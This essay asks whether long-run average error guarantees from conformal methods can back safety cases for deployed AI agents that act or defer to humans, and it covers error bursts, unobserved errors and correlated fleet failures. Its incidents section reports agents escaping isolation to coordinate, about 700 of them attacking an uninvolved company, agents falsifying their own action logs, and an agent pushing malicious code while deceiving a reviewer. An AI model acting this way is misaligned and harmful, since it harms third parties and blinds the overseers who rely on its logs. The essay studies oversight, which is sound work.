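# Can long-run average error guarantees support safety claims for deployed AI agents?

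## What does a long-run average error guarantee promise?

A long-run average error guarantee is a mathematical proof that, as a system makes more and more decisions, the fraction it gets wrong approaches a level the operator chose beforehand. It does not specify when the errors will occur. Statisticians developed such proofs for forecasting. For example, someone using a model to predict a range for the next day's market volatility might want the range to be wrong on no more than one day in ten. Researchers have since applied the mathematics to systems that act, such as robots that move through crowds and AI agents built on large language models. The proofs are attractive because they assume almost nothing about the data, so they still hold when conditions change in ways that nobody modelled.

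An operator might want to cite such a proof in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An average is a natural measure for harms that add up one at a time. It is much less clear that an average helps when a few failures happening together could be catastrophic. Whether it does depends first on what the proof covers.

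### Acting, deferring and counting errors

These agents either act alone or defer, which means handing the decision to a human or taking a safe default. For each decision, the agent scores its own uncertainty and acts only if the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold gives the agent more autonomy and usually leads to more errors.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tests a system in which several language models deliberate over a test question and then either answer or defer, under a cap on wrong actions. With the cap at 10 per cent, the system deferred on every question in every dataset. With the cap at 15 per cent, it answered about 30 per cent of questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and about 75 per cent in BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Its wrong answers came to 0.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 1.1 per cent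 on BBH, far under the cap.

A guarantee covers a sequence of decisions, or rounds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The error indicator errₜ is 1 if the decision at round t turns out wrong and 0 otherwise. A deferred decision normally counts as 0. The operator chooses the target error rate α, the fraction of decisions that may be wrong, so α = 0.01 allows about ten errors in a thousand rounds.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes the error rate over all rounds from the error rate over only those rounds in which the system released its output. Suppose an agent defers nine decisions in ten and errs on 1 per cent of all rounds. It meets a 1 per cent target over all rounds, but one in ten of the actions it takes is wrong. The methods below control the error rate over all rounds unless stated otherwise.

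### Adaptive conformal inference

The standard method comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). It builds on conformal prediction, which turns any predictive model's single guess into a prediction set, a range or list of answers meant to contain the true one. The user scores how poorly the model fits each of a batch of past cases, the calibration sample, and finds the cut-off that all but a fraction α of the scores fall below. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores below this cut-off. If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the true answer's score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores, so the set misses it with probability about α.

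Exchangeability fails as soon as the world drifts. Gibbs and Candès therefore let the level itself move. They start from some α₁, usually α, and after each outcome apply

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small positive step size. An error lowers the level, which widens the next prediction set. A correct round raises the level a little, and the next set shrinks. For an agent that acts only when its prediction set leaves one option, a low level means more deferral and a high level more autonomy.

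The proof is bookkeeping. Write out the update for rounds 1 to n and add the lines up. Each intermediate level appears once on the left and once on the right, so all of them cancel (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes), and only the two ends remain. With Eₙ for the number of errors in n rounds:

Eₙ − αn = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / γ.

This is an identity. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary picked, and it involves no probability. What is left is to show that the level cannot wander off. Below zero the prediction set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss, and the level can only climb. Above one the set is empty and must miss, so the level can only fall. One step moves the level by less than γ, hence it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Putting those limits into the identity gives the published bound: the observed error rate Eₙ/n differs from α by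 at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γn).

With α = α₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the error rate can differ from α by at most 199/n. This bound covers both directions, but the 199 is the largest number of errors by which the count can fall below αn, which is harmless. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) bounds the upper side separately, showing that the error rate is at most α + (α + γ)/(γn). With the same settings, the count can exceed αn by at most 3 errors at any horizon, so the error rate is at most 1.3 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 1.003 per cent after 100,000. The two-sided bound would give looser ceilings of 20.9 per cent and 1.2 per cent.

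With these numbers, each error lowers the level by 0.00495 and each clean round raises it by 0.00005, so one error cancels 99 clean rounds. If the agent errs in its first three rounds, the level drops from 0.01 to −0.00485. The agent must then defer for 97 rounds, until the level is back at zero. A larger step tightens the bound but makes behaviour more erratic. With γ = 0.05, a single early error forces 79 deferrals in a row. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels and still adapted to the shifts in their data.

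The shortfall matters even though it looks harmless, because it loosens the threshold. Fang rewrites the level as α + γ(αt − Eₜ), which shows that the level rises when errors run below the allowance. After 5,000 rounds without an error in the example, the level is 0.26 and the agent has made fifty fewer errors than allowed. The long-run average guarantee would still hold if the agent then made those fifty errors in a burst.

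Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility with a 10 per cent target error rate. They measured coverage, the share of days on which the set contained the true value, over moving windows of 500 trading days. They examined twelve stocks and displayed four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that independent errors at a 10 per cent rate would produce. That is encouraging for forecasting, though an average over two years of trading can hide a week of frequent errors. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023), Gibbs and Candès report a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method may hit its average without ever learning the right level, by swinging between too strict and too loose so that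 the two kinds of mistake cancel. The identity above permits this. Gibbs and Candès responded with a version that tunes the step size as it runs, and they give empirical evidence that it does not swing in this way.

### From prediction sets to actions

Users care about what an agent does, and a prediction set is only an intermediate step. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) removes that step by attaching a parameter λ directly to the decision rule, with higher values for bolder behaviour. For example, λ might set how close a robot passes to people, or when a controller switches from its normal policy to a safe backup. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, of which the error indicator is a special case. It then applies the familiar update λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(α − ℓₜ), which gives the same telescoping sum.

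For prediction sets, a safe extreme always exists, since a set containing every answer cannot miss. Decisions come with no such extreme. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the decision rules are "eventually safe". There must be a dial setting λ* and a number of rounds K such that, if the dial stays at or below λ* for K rounds, the average loss over those K rounds is no higher than the target, whatever inputs arrive. Under that assumption the average loss after n rounds is at most

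α + ((λ₁ − λ*)/γ + K) / n.

If deferral works immediately and never fails, then K = 1 and λ* = 0, and the earlier settings again give an excess of 3 errors.

Deferral to people rarely meets that standard. At a target of 1 per cent, with errors counted as 0 or 1, any K below 100 requires the human reviewer to make no mistakes over K consecutive deferred decisions. With K = 100 the reviewer may make one mistake per hundred, but the permitted excess grows from 3 errors to 102, and the ceiling after 1,000 rounds grows from 1.3 to 11.2 per cent. Lekeufack and colleagues state that a safe decision is not guaranteed to exist and that its existence depends on knowledge of the domain. The proof no longer applies if the reviewer approves requests out of habit or if the default itself does damage.

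Tu and Giesecke (2026) face the same problem in forecasting in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*. Their method falls back on a wide but finite prediction set. Because this set can miss, the level has no automatic lower bound. To restore the guarantee, they assume that the fallback's chance of missing, given everything seen so far, is below α by at least a fixed margin in every round.

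Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy junction, using recorded pedestrian movements. They compared their controller with a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw zones around predicted pedestrian positions. When the zones grew so large that no path was left, the robot's fallback was to stand still, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. The planner ended in a collision at all three step sizes tried. The new controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. It avoided collisions at its three larger step sizes. At the smallest, it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still hit someone. This was one scene from one dataset, but it shows that a system can meet its average target and still break a safety requirement.

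For prediction sets, the unused error allowance stops at 199 errors, because a level above one produces empty sets, which are always wrong. The allowance can keep growing when the method controls actions, because an agent at full autonomy need not err. If the agent acts on every decision with an error rate of 0.1 per cent against a 1 per cent target, it accumulates roughly 900 unused errors over 100,000 rounds, and the dial keeps climbing. An operator can cap the dial, which discards the surplus. The upper bound on errors still holds, because the cap can only lower later settings.

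### Errors that nobody observes

Every update uses errₜ, so a person or a program must determine whether the decision was wrong. In volatility forecasting, the outcome is known the next day. When an agent edits a database or answers a patient's question, an error may go unnoticed for months or forever. Khosravi and Huo consider a hospital assistant whose outputs pass through an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations to guidelines. They note that their guarantee covers only what the check flags, and that other harms need other safeguards.

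If the operator records undetected errors as correct rounds, the identity still holds, but only for recorded errors. If the checks catch one error in ten, a recorded rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 10 per cent. If they catch none, the level in the worked example takes 19,800 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 1, after which the agent acts alone on everything.

A more careful operator would leave the level unchanged whenever the outcome is unknown, as Tu and Giesecke do. This avoids counting unknown outcomes as correct but does not recover the missing information. They prove that the data restrict the true error probability at a round only to an interval. Its lower end is the share of outcomes revealed times the error rate among them, and its upper end adds the whole unrevealed share. If an operator learns one outcome in five and finds 1 per cent of those wrong, the overall error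 probability could be anything from 0.2 to 80.2 per cent. A longer run does not help, because misses on the unrevealed rounds, in their words, "leave no trace". Narrowing the interval requires an assumption, and theirs is that outcomes go missing completely at random. Their method held up well in stress tests that broke this assumption, but they ran those tests by hiding outcomes they already had, which an operator in the field cannot do.

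It is hard to believe that agents' outcomes are missing at random, because which outcomes come to light depends on what the agent did. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) argues that when a system's own outputs determine what gets logged, adaptive conformal inference and related methods calibrate on the biased record and do not detect the bias. Limited computing budgets can cause a similar problem. If an evaluator stops long agent runs early to save computing time, it never sees how they would have ended, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) notes that "censoring hides coverage errors".

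Act-or-defer systems may be the extreme case, because a human who takes over a decision supplies the right answer, while a decision that the agent takes alone may never get one. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that, at each round, either predicts and learns nothing or asks for the true label and makes no prediction. The paper's remedy is to ask at random, because a random sample of labels gives an unbiased estimate of how every threshold would have performed, including on rounds without labels. The share of rounds used to ask for labels can shrink as one over the cube root of the number of rounds, which is about 2 per cent for 100,000 rounds.

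This guarantee tightens more slowly. In Skalse and colleagues' bound, expected coverage falls short of the chosen parameter by up to (2√ln M + 1) divided by the cube root of the number of rounds, where M is the number of candidate thresholds. With 32 thresholds, the shortfall can be about 10 percentage points at 100,000 rounds, and reducing it to 1 point takes about a hundred million rounds. The bound is somewhat conservative because it counts each question as a miss. Skalse and colleagues also tried the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and thirteen kinds of risk. On prompts rewritten to evade detection, the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 79 to 59 per cent. The method received only about 5 per cent of the labels, but its coverage stayed above the theoretical floor, and its prediction sets were not much larger than those of adaptive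 conformal inference with every label. Random audits therefore work, but most deployments cannot prove a 1 per cent error rate from audits alone.

### Four kinds of promise

Papers in this field use "valid" in several senses, and someone who confuses them in a safety case can claim far more than has been proved. Khosravi and Huo sort earlier methods by type of validity, and Fang states the types formally. Four types matter most for agents. In the table, δ is a small probability of failure that the user picks.

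| Promise | Quantity held near or below α | Usual assumptions | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Share of errors in one stream, plus a term that shrinks as rounds accumulate | Observed outcomes and a safe fallback; none about the data | Errors bunched at any point in the stream |
| Marginal | Chance of error at one round, averaged over cases and calibration samples | Exchangeable data | A bad threshold from an unlucky calibration sample |
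| High probability over calibration samples | Chance of error with the threshold actually in use, for all but a share δ of calibration samples | Independent data from one unchanging source | Failure once conditions drift; no cover for a whole run |
| Anytime-valid | A stated error rate at every moment of one deployment at once, with probability at least 1 − δ | Depends on the method | A deployment among the unlucky share δ; bunching, if the stated rate is itself an average |

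In the hospital example, the contract allows the automatic check to flag at most 5 per cent of released answers. A marginal guarantee of 5 per cent could hold even if half of all hospitals ran at 1 per cent and the other half at 9, so an individual hospital could still exceed its limit. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.1 means that at most one calibration sample in ten yields a threshold worse than the target, but it no longer holds when the mix of patients changes. A long-run average guarantee applies to this hospital's own stream of answers but doesn't control early clusters of flagged answers. Khosravi and Huo object that averages "cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their method gives an anytime-valid bound, which holds whenever the hospital checks it, including straight after a bad week.

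A safety engineer might want a low chance of error at every round, whatever happens next, but no row of the table offers this. Fang proves that no method can guarantee it with informative prediction sets and no assumptions about how conditions change. The system commits before the outcome exists, so an unannounced change can make the next decision fail almost surely. One such failure barely changes an average over thousands of rounds, which is why average error can be guaranteed in this setting even though per-round error cannot.

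Fang also distinguishes the errors a system made from its chance of making them. An agent with a true error rate of 2 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 independent decisions without a mistake. Its realised average error would then be zero, even though its true rate is double a target of 1 per cent. Adaptive conformal inference bounds only the realised average. Conversely, Liu (2026) points out in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* that even a system whose chance of error is exactly α at every round will sometimes, by bad luck, make more errors than α allows. Ruling that out requires a hard running budget, under which the count of errors may never exceed α times the number of rounds so far. At a 1 per cent target, an agent under such a budget would have to defer all of its first 99 decisions.

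## Can the average hold while the failures arrive together?

The average can hold even if every error arrives in one unbroken block. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a predictor that does not use its data and requires only the total number of rounds in advance. For all but the last α share of rounds, where α is the target error rate, it gives the widest possible prediction set, which cannot miss. For the rest it gives the narrowest, which misses every time unless the underlying forecast is exactly right. Over 100,000 rounds with a 1 per cent target, this produces 99,000 rounds without error and then 1,000 errors in a row.

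The final error rate is 1 per cent, and for a run of any length it differs from the target by at most one divided by the number of rounds. The block of errors would even satisfy a hard running budget, because the error count stays below 1 per cent of the rounds so far until the last round. Bhatnagar and colleagues use the example to argue that forecasters should not judge a method by its average alone. They add that the predictor could instead alternate wide and narrow sets, which would spread out the errors and give the same average.

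### Bursts from a working controller

Unlike a predictor that ignores its data, adaptive conformal inference reacts to errors, but it also allows long bursts of them. With the earlier settings (α = 0.01, γ = 0.005), 19,800 clean rounds raise the level from 0.01 to 1. The next 202 errors lower it to 0.0001, which is still above zero, so an adversary can cause one more, making 203 in a row. The error rate over all 20,003 rounds is 1.015 per cent. That is 2.97 errors more than a rate of exactly 1 per cent would give, just within the excess of 3 that the guarantee permits.

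For prediction sets, this stream is very contrived. The sets shrink as the level rises, yet the true answer must keep falling inside them. At a level of 0.5, the set holds only answers that fit better than the median past case, and near 1 it holds almost nothing. If the scores were independent draws from an unchanging source, the chance of 19,800 error-free rounds would be about e^−20,000. The stream needs an adversary who watches the level and picks each outcome in response.

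Agents that act can get into this position by performing well. Suppose the agent with 5,000 clean rounds in the earlier example is a coding agent making routine changes. A supplier then alters an interface the agent relies on, and the agent keeps making changes, which no longer work, with the same confidence as before. It can make 53 errors in a row before the level reaches zero and forces it to defer. Its error rate over the whole period is 1.05 per cent. This worst case requires the agent to stay confident while making errors. If its uncertainty scores rose after the change, the falling threshold would catch the bad decisions sooner and the burst would be shorter.

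### Failures across copies

Operators often run many copies of one agent, and copies can fail on the same day. Suppose 1,200 agents each make one decision a day, and 1 per cent of all decisions are wrong. Twelve agents could fail every day, or none could fail for about 58 days and then 700 could fail at once. Either way, the agents make 700 errors in 70,000 decisions.

If each failure does a fixed amount of damage, such as one refund paid by mistake, the two fleets do equal harm. But many harms grow faster than the number of failures. A support team that can correct 12 bad decisions in a day may be unable to handle 700, and a service with spare capacity survives losing 12 of its 1,200 machines but not 700. If harm grows with the square of the day's failures, the steady fleet accumulates 8,400 units of harm and the clustered fleet 490,000, which is 58 times as much. If instead the first failure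 of the day shuts the service down and later ones add little, the clustered fleet does less harm, because it has one shutdown rather than 58. The average alone therefore does not show which fleet is safer, though in catastrophes harm usually grows faster than the number of failures.

Independent failures would almost never produce the clustered fleet's pattern. With 1,200 agents and a 1 per cent chance of failure each, the daily count would average 12 and rarely go above 25. For 700 to fail in a day, something must link them. It may be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together. Copies of an agent share the same trained weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so they share the same flaws. Or the failure may spread, with one agent's mistake making the next agent's more likely.

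Studying a single agent cannot distinguish the two fleets, because the agent fails on about one day in a hundred in both. But if one agent has failed today, the chance that another particular agent has also failed is about 1 per cent in the steady fleet and 58 per cent in the clustered one.

It also matters whether each copy has its own controller. With the settings above, a new copy can err three times in a row before it must defer. If 1,200 new copies all do so, they make 3,600 errors in their first three rounds, and all 1,200 guarantees still hold. A copy that shuts down after fifty decisions never reaches the long run, and it can make up to 3 errors more than the target allows, for a maximum error rate of 7 per cent.

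A controller shared by all the copies would count every error in one stream, but the copies may act before anyone learns how the others' decisions turned out, so the level can only adjust afterwards. If all 1,200 agents act at the same level and all of them fail, the error count can exceed its allowance by almost 1,190, whereas in a one-at-a-time stream it could exceed it by only 3. If 700 agents fail together while the level is at 0.01, the level drops to −3.43, and the whole fleet must then defer for 57 days while it climbs back. The long-run average still holds because the agents make no decisions alone during that time, but the deferral doesn't undo the 700 failures.

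### Two incidents in 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents failed together in July 2026 during cyber-security tests at OpenAI. For the investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the task.

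Both kinds of link seem to have been present. The common cause was an oversight in the benchmark, which had given many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat tasks with no solution. The failure then spread through the messages. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work originating with that agent. METR also reports that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This is direct evidence of harm that can grow faster than the number of agents involved.

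The proportion of 700 in 1,200 counts only agents that had already found the others. The attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched. An operator who counted each attacking agent as one error and set a target of 5 per cent would have found the fleet within its target.

Agents in the incident also researched ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the logs that METR examined contained small falsified passages. An operator may therefore miss errors because agents hid them, as well as because nobody checked. METR's figures are approximate because its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

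*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in all. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

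If the 19 actions had been spread independently and at random across the 122 runs, they would have occurred in about 18 runs instead of 10. Part of this gap arises because the models took these actions at different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions but only 43 of the runs, and the other 2 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Spreading the 17 actions at random across the Mythos 5 runs would have put them in about 14 runs, but they occurred in 9. The actions therefore clustered even within one model, as expected given AISI's report that most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

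The runs were not independent either. One agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents with a solvable task behaved the same way.

The error rate in this incident would be close to zero if it were measured per step instead of per run. The rate per run was 8 per cent. AISI does not give the number of steps in a run, but if the runs had averaged 1,000 steps each, the 19 bad actions would be 0.016 per cent of all steps.

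The two incidents show that agents can fail together, through shared faults and through contact with one another, even when their operators meant to keep them apart. They don't give a failure rate that an operator could apply to ordinary use, because both took place in tests of hacking ability, some of the tasks were impossible, and AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. None of the agents worked under an act-or-defer controller, so the incidents don't test the guarantee itself. To estimate the risk for a deployed fleet, an operator would also need to know how often two copies make the same mistake in everyday work, which the incidents don't show.

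### How fast a controller can recover

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that the long bursts above depend on avoidable choices. A controller that starts near its target allows only a few errors in a row. Longer runs need a large stock of unused allowance. An operator can cap the level to stop that stock from building up, or choose a larger step to use it up faster. At a 1 per cent target, the longest possible runs of errors are as follows.

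| Step size γ | Highest level allowed | Clean rounds needed to reach it from 0.01 | Longest run of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 19,800 | 203 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 800 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1,980 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 80 | 2 |

The cap also limits errors that are not consecutive. The telescoping sum from the original proof works just as well on a stretch in the middle of the stream. If the level never exceeds a cap c, then any w rounds in a row contain fewer than

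αw + c/γ + 1

errors. With γ = 0.005, a stretch of 1,000 rounds can contain at most 210 errors without a cap and at most 20 with a cap of 0.05. This holds for every stretch of the stream and for any data, so it is a real safety improvement over the bare average.

This limits autonomy, because an agent that could safely act alone at a higher level has to defer more than it needs to. A larger step makes behaviour more erratic, as noted earlier, but *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) points out that a small step adapts slowly after a big shift. The formula also assumes that deferral never fails and that each outcome arrives before the next decision. Slow feedback breaks the second assumption, as does a fleet of agents that acts all at once.

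### Guarantees over shorter windows

Other methods aim for good behaviour in every period as well as over the whole run. The self-tuning method of Gibbs and Candès runs several controllers side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 in their experiments, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. The user chooses the length of window that matters, and Gibbs and Candès chose 500 rounds. Their theorem limits how far the method's level can be, on average over any window of that length, from the ideal level at which the chance of error would be exactly α.

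Turning this into a limit on errors requires further assumptions, chiefly that the chance of error changes smoothly as the level moves. The limit loosens as the ideal level moves more within the window, so it is weakest after an abrupt change, when a burst of errors is most likely. Gibbs and Candès found that their recommended settings can leave the long-run average slightly off target, though too little to matter in their examples. Settings that fade over time would restore the exact average, but Gibbs and Candès advise against them in most situations because the method would then rely more on old data.

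Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and cover windows of every length at once. Their method keeps starting new controllers, each of which lasts for a limited period, and combines those currently active. What they bound is regret, a measure of how much worse a method did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The controllers adjust a radius, the half-width of a prediction interval. Each round carries a penalty of α for every unit by which the radius was too large and 1 − α for every unit by which it was too small. The regret over a window is the total penalty minus the total that the best single radius for that window would have incurred. For every window of k rounds in a run of T rounds, they prove that it is at most

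15D√(k(ln T + 1)),

where D is the largest radius that could ever be needed.

This bound is too loose to help for short windows. In a run of 100,000 rounds with a 1 per cent target, a predictor that always gave a radius of zero and missed by the full D every time would still satisfy the bound on any window of up to about 2,870 rounds. The method does far better in practice than its bound requires. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on 4,227 daily time series with a 10 per cent target and measured the error rate in the worst 20-step stretch of each. With forecasts from a model built on decision trees, that rate differed from the target by an average of 47 percentage points for a standard method that does not adapt to shifts, 31 for Gibbs and Candès's self-tuning method, and 21 for the new method. The new method therefore made roughly six errors in 20 steps, where the target allows two. On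 hourly series its difference from the target was 14 points, which is close to what independent errors at a steady 10 per cent would produce by chance.

Low regret does not, however, guarantee few errors. Liu and colleagues discuss an example in which the correct radius never changes and the predictor's radius is too large by 1/√t at round t. Its regret grows slowly and its error rate is zero, whatever the target error rate was. The reverse case is more worrying. A predictor whose radius is too small by 1/√t misses on every round, yet its total penalty over T rounds is below 2√T, which is about 632 for 100,000 rounds. A narrow miss adds little to regret. That is reasonable for a forecast of market volatility, but when an agent deletes the wrong file, the loss is the same however narrow the margin of confidence was.

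Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, confirm that bounding ordinary regret does not usefully control errors when an adversary chooses the data. Liu and colleagues identify a stricter form, linearised regret, that does control them, but their theorem again concerns the average over the whole run.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove a limit on the error rate itself in every window, under assumptions about how smoothly the data behave. In the most favourable case, the permitted deviation shrinks as one over the fourth root of the window's length. Ignoring constants and any drift in the data, the permitted deviation is 10 percentage points for a window of 10,000 rounds and 1 point for a window of 100 million.

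Ramalingam and colleagues offer a different kind of local control by extending adaptive conformal inference so that the average holds separately within groups of rounds, as long as the system can tell at the start of a round which groups the round belongs to. An operator could use this against clustering by grouping all the rounds that fall within an hour after a recorded error. The long-run error rate in those rounds would then also approach the target. But a group's error count can miss its target by an amount that grows with the square root of the total number of rounds, which is about 316 for 100,000 rounds before constants. Ramalingam and colleagues saw much slower growth in their experiments and conjecture that a tighter bound holds for simple yes-or-no groups. Until someone proves it, the guarantee is informative only for groups with many thousands of rounds, far more than a single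 bad afternoon contains.

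## For which kinds of error is an average the right measure?

An average is the right measure when each error does a similar, tolerable amount of harm that the operator can soon find and undo. For example, an agent might approve small refunds for a shop. A wrong approval costs about £20 and appears in the accounts within a day, and the shop can usually get the money back. With a 1 per cent target over 100,000 decisions, the upper bound in the earlier worked example is 1,003 errors, so the shop loses at most about £20,060 and can set that sum aside in advance. As with the two fleets earlier, the total is the same even if the errors are bunched together. A stricter guarantee would make the agent defer more often, with very little benefit to the shop.

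An average error rate is not a reliable measure of harm when errors differ greatly in size, because their number doesn't determine the total harm. It is also unreliable when detection is slow, because the controller keeps the same setting while errors accumulate. An irreversible error may do harm in every later round, but the error indicator counts it only once.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most proofs about learning agents assume no single mistake is too harmful, for example because the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt. This is reasonable when mistakes can be reversed, as with a coding agent whose changes the operator can roll back from a backup, but it is false for a surgical robot. Plaut and colleagues call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, so the term covers a serious medical error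 as well as a society-wide disaster.

### When one error is enough

Suppose each decision carries a probability p of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T decisions safely is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If each decision has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, even if the decisions are not independent. With p = 0.0001, this chance is about 63 per cent over 10,000 decisions. Keeping it to 1 per cent requires a p of about 0.000001, and a run ten times as long requires a p ten times smaller again. Yet a run of 10,000 decisions with one catastrophe and no other errors has an error rate of only 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of a 1 per cent target.

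Most errors can be repaired, so the chance of catastrophe on any one decision is lower than the error rate. If the agent errs on 1 per cent of decisions and one error in a thousand is irreparable, that chance is 0.00001, which adds up to about 10 per cent over 10,000 decisions. Cutting the target error rate to 0.1 per cent would lower the total to about 1 per cent, but only if the share of irreparable errors stays at one in a thousand. A long-run average error guarantee does not ensure this, because it limits only the number of errors and not the share that are irreparable.

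The operator might instead count only catastrophes as errors and set the target error rate α at one in a million. But Fang's bound for adaptive conformal inference lets the error count exceed αn by 1 + α/γ, which is more than one however small α is, so the guarantee always permits at least one catastrophe. A hard running budget would remove that allowance, but the agent would have to defer its first 999,999 decisions.

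### Multiplying the chances

Plaut and colleagues built a model of learning around the overall chance of catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds has about a 37 per cent chance of doing so. An agent with a payoff of 1 in every round except the last, where its payoff is 0, has the same average payoff but no chance of avoiding catastrophe.

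The agent never observes these payoffs, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe minus its own. A good agent's expected regret approaches zero as runs get longer, while it asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

Advice on one input is useful for another only if similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent faces input x but copies what the mentor would do for input x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L‖x − x′‖, a constant L times the distance between the inputs. They call this local generalisation.

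Even so, their first theorem is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, then in the worst case its expected regret goes to 1 as the run grows, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe while the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from answers about one.

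With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes do little harm. Formally, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of action a class can reproduce. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. Before taking an action,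 it also checks whether the mentor recommended that action for a similar input. If not, it asks the mentor, which limits the risk from each mistake.

Together, the two limits make the total risk fall as the number of rounds grows. If a single number describes each input, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes over a million rounds, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1 per cent. Over a billion rounds it makes about 1,000 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. The share of rounds in which the agent asks also falls, from about 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

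Total risk is lower on longer runs because the agent knows the length of the run beforehand and, on a longer run, asks about inputs that it would have treated as familiar on a shorter one. Within a single run, the running total can still only rise. Standard results in online learning require only that average regret fall to zero, so total regret can grow, often like √T. If those numbers were catastrophe risks, a run of 10,000 rounds would have a total risk of 100, an average of 1 per cent per round, and the agent would have practically no chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

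An operator can safely budget for catastrophe by adding up the risks in each round, because the sum is never smaller than the chance of at least one catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's summed excess risk over the mentor's also shrinks to zero. But it is a mistake to divide the sum by the number of rounds and judge the agent by that average.

These results compare the agent with its mentor, so they provide little assurance of safety if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is almost always safe. Being almost always safe is a demanding standard for the human reviewers discussed earlier.

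### Errors that change what comes next

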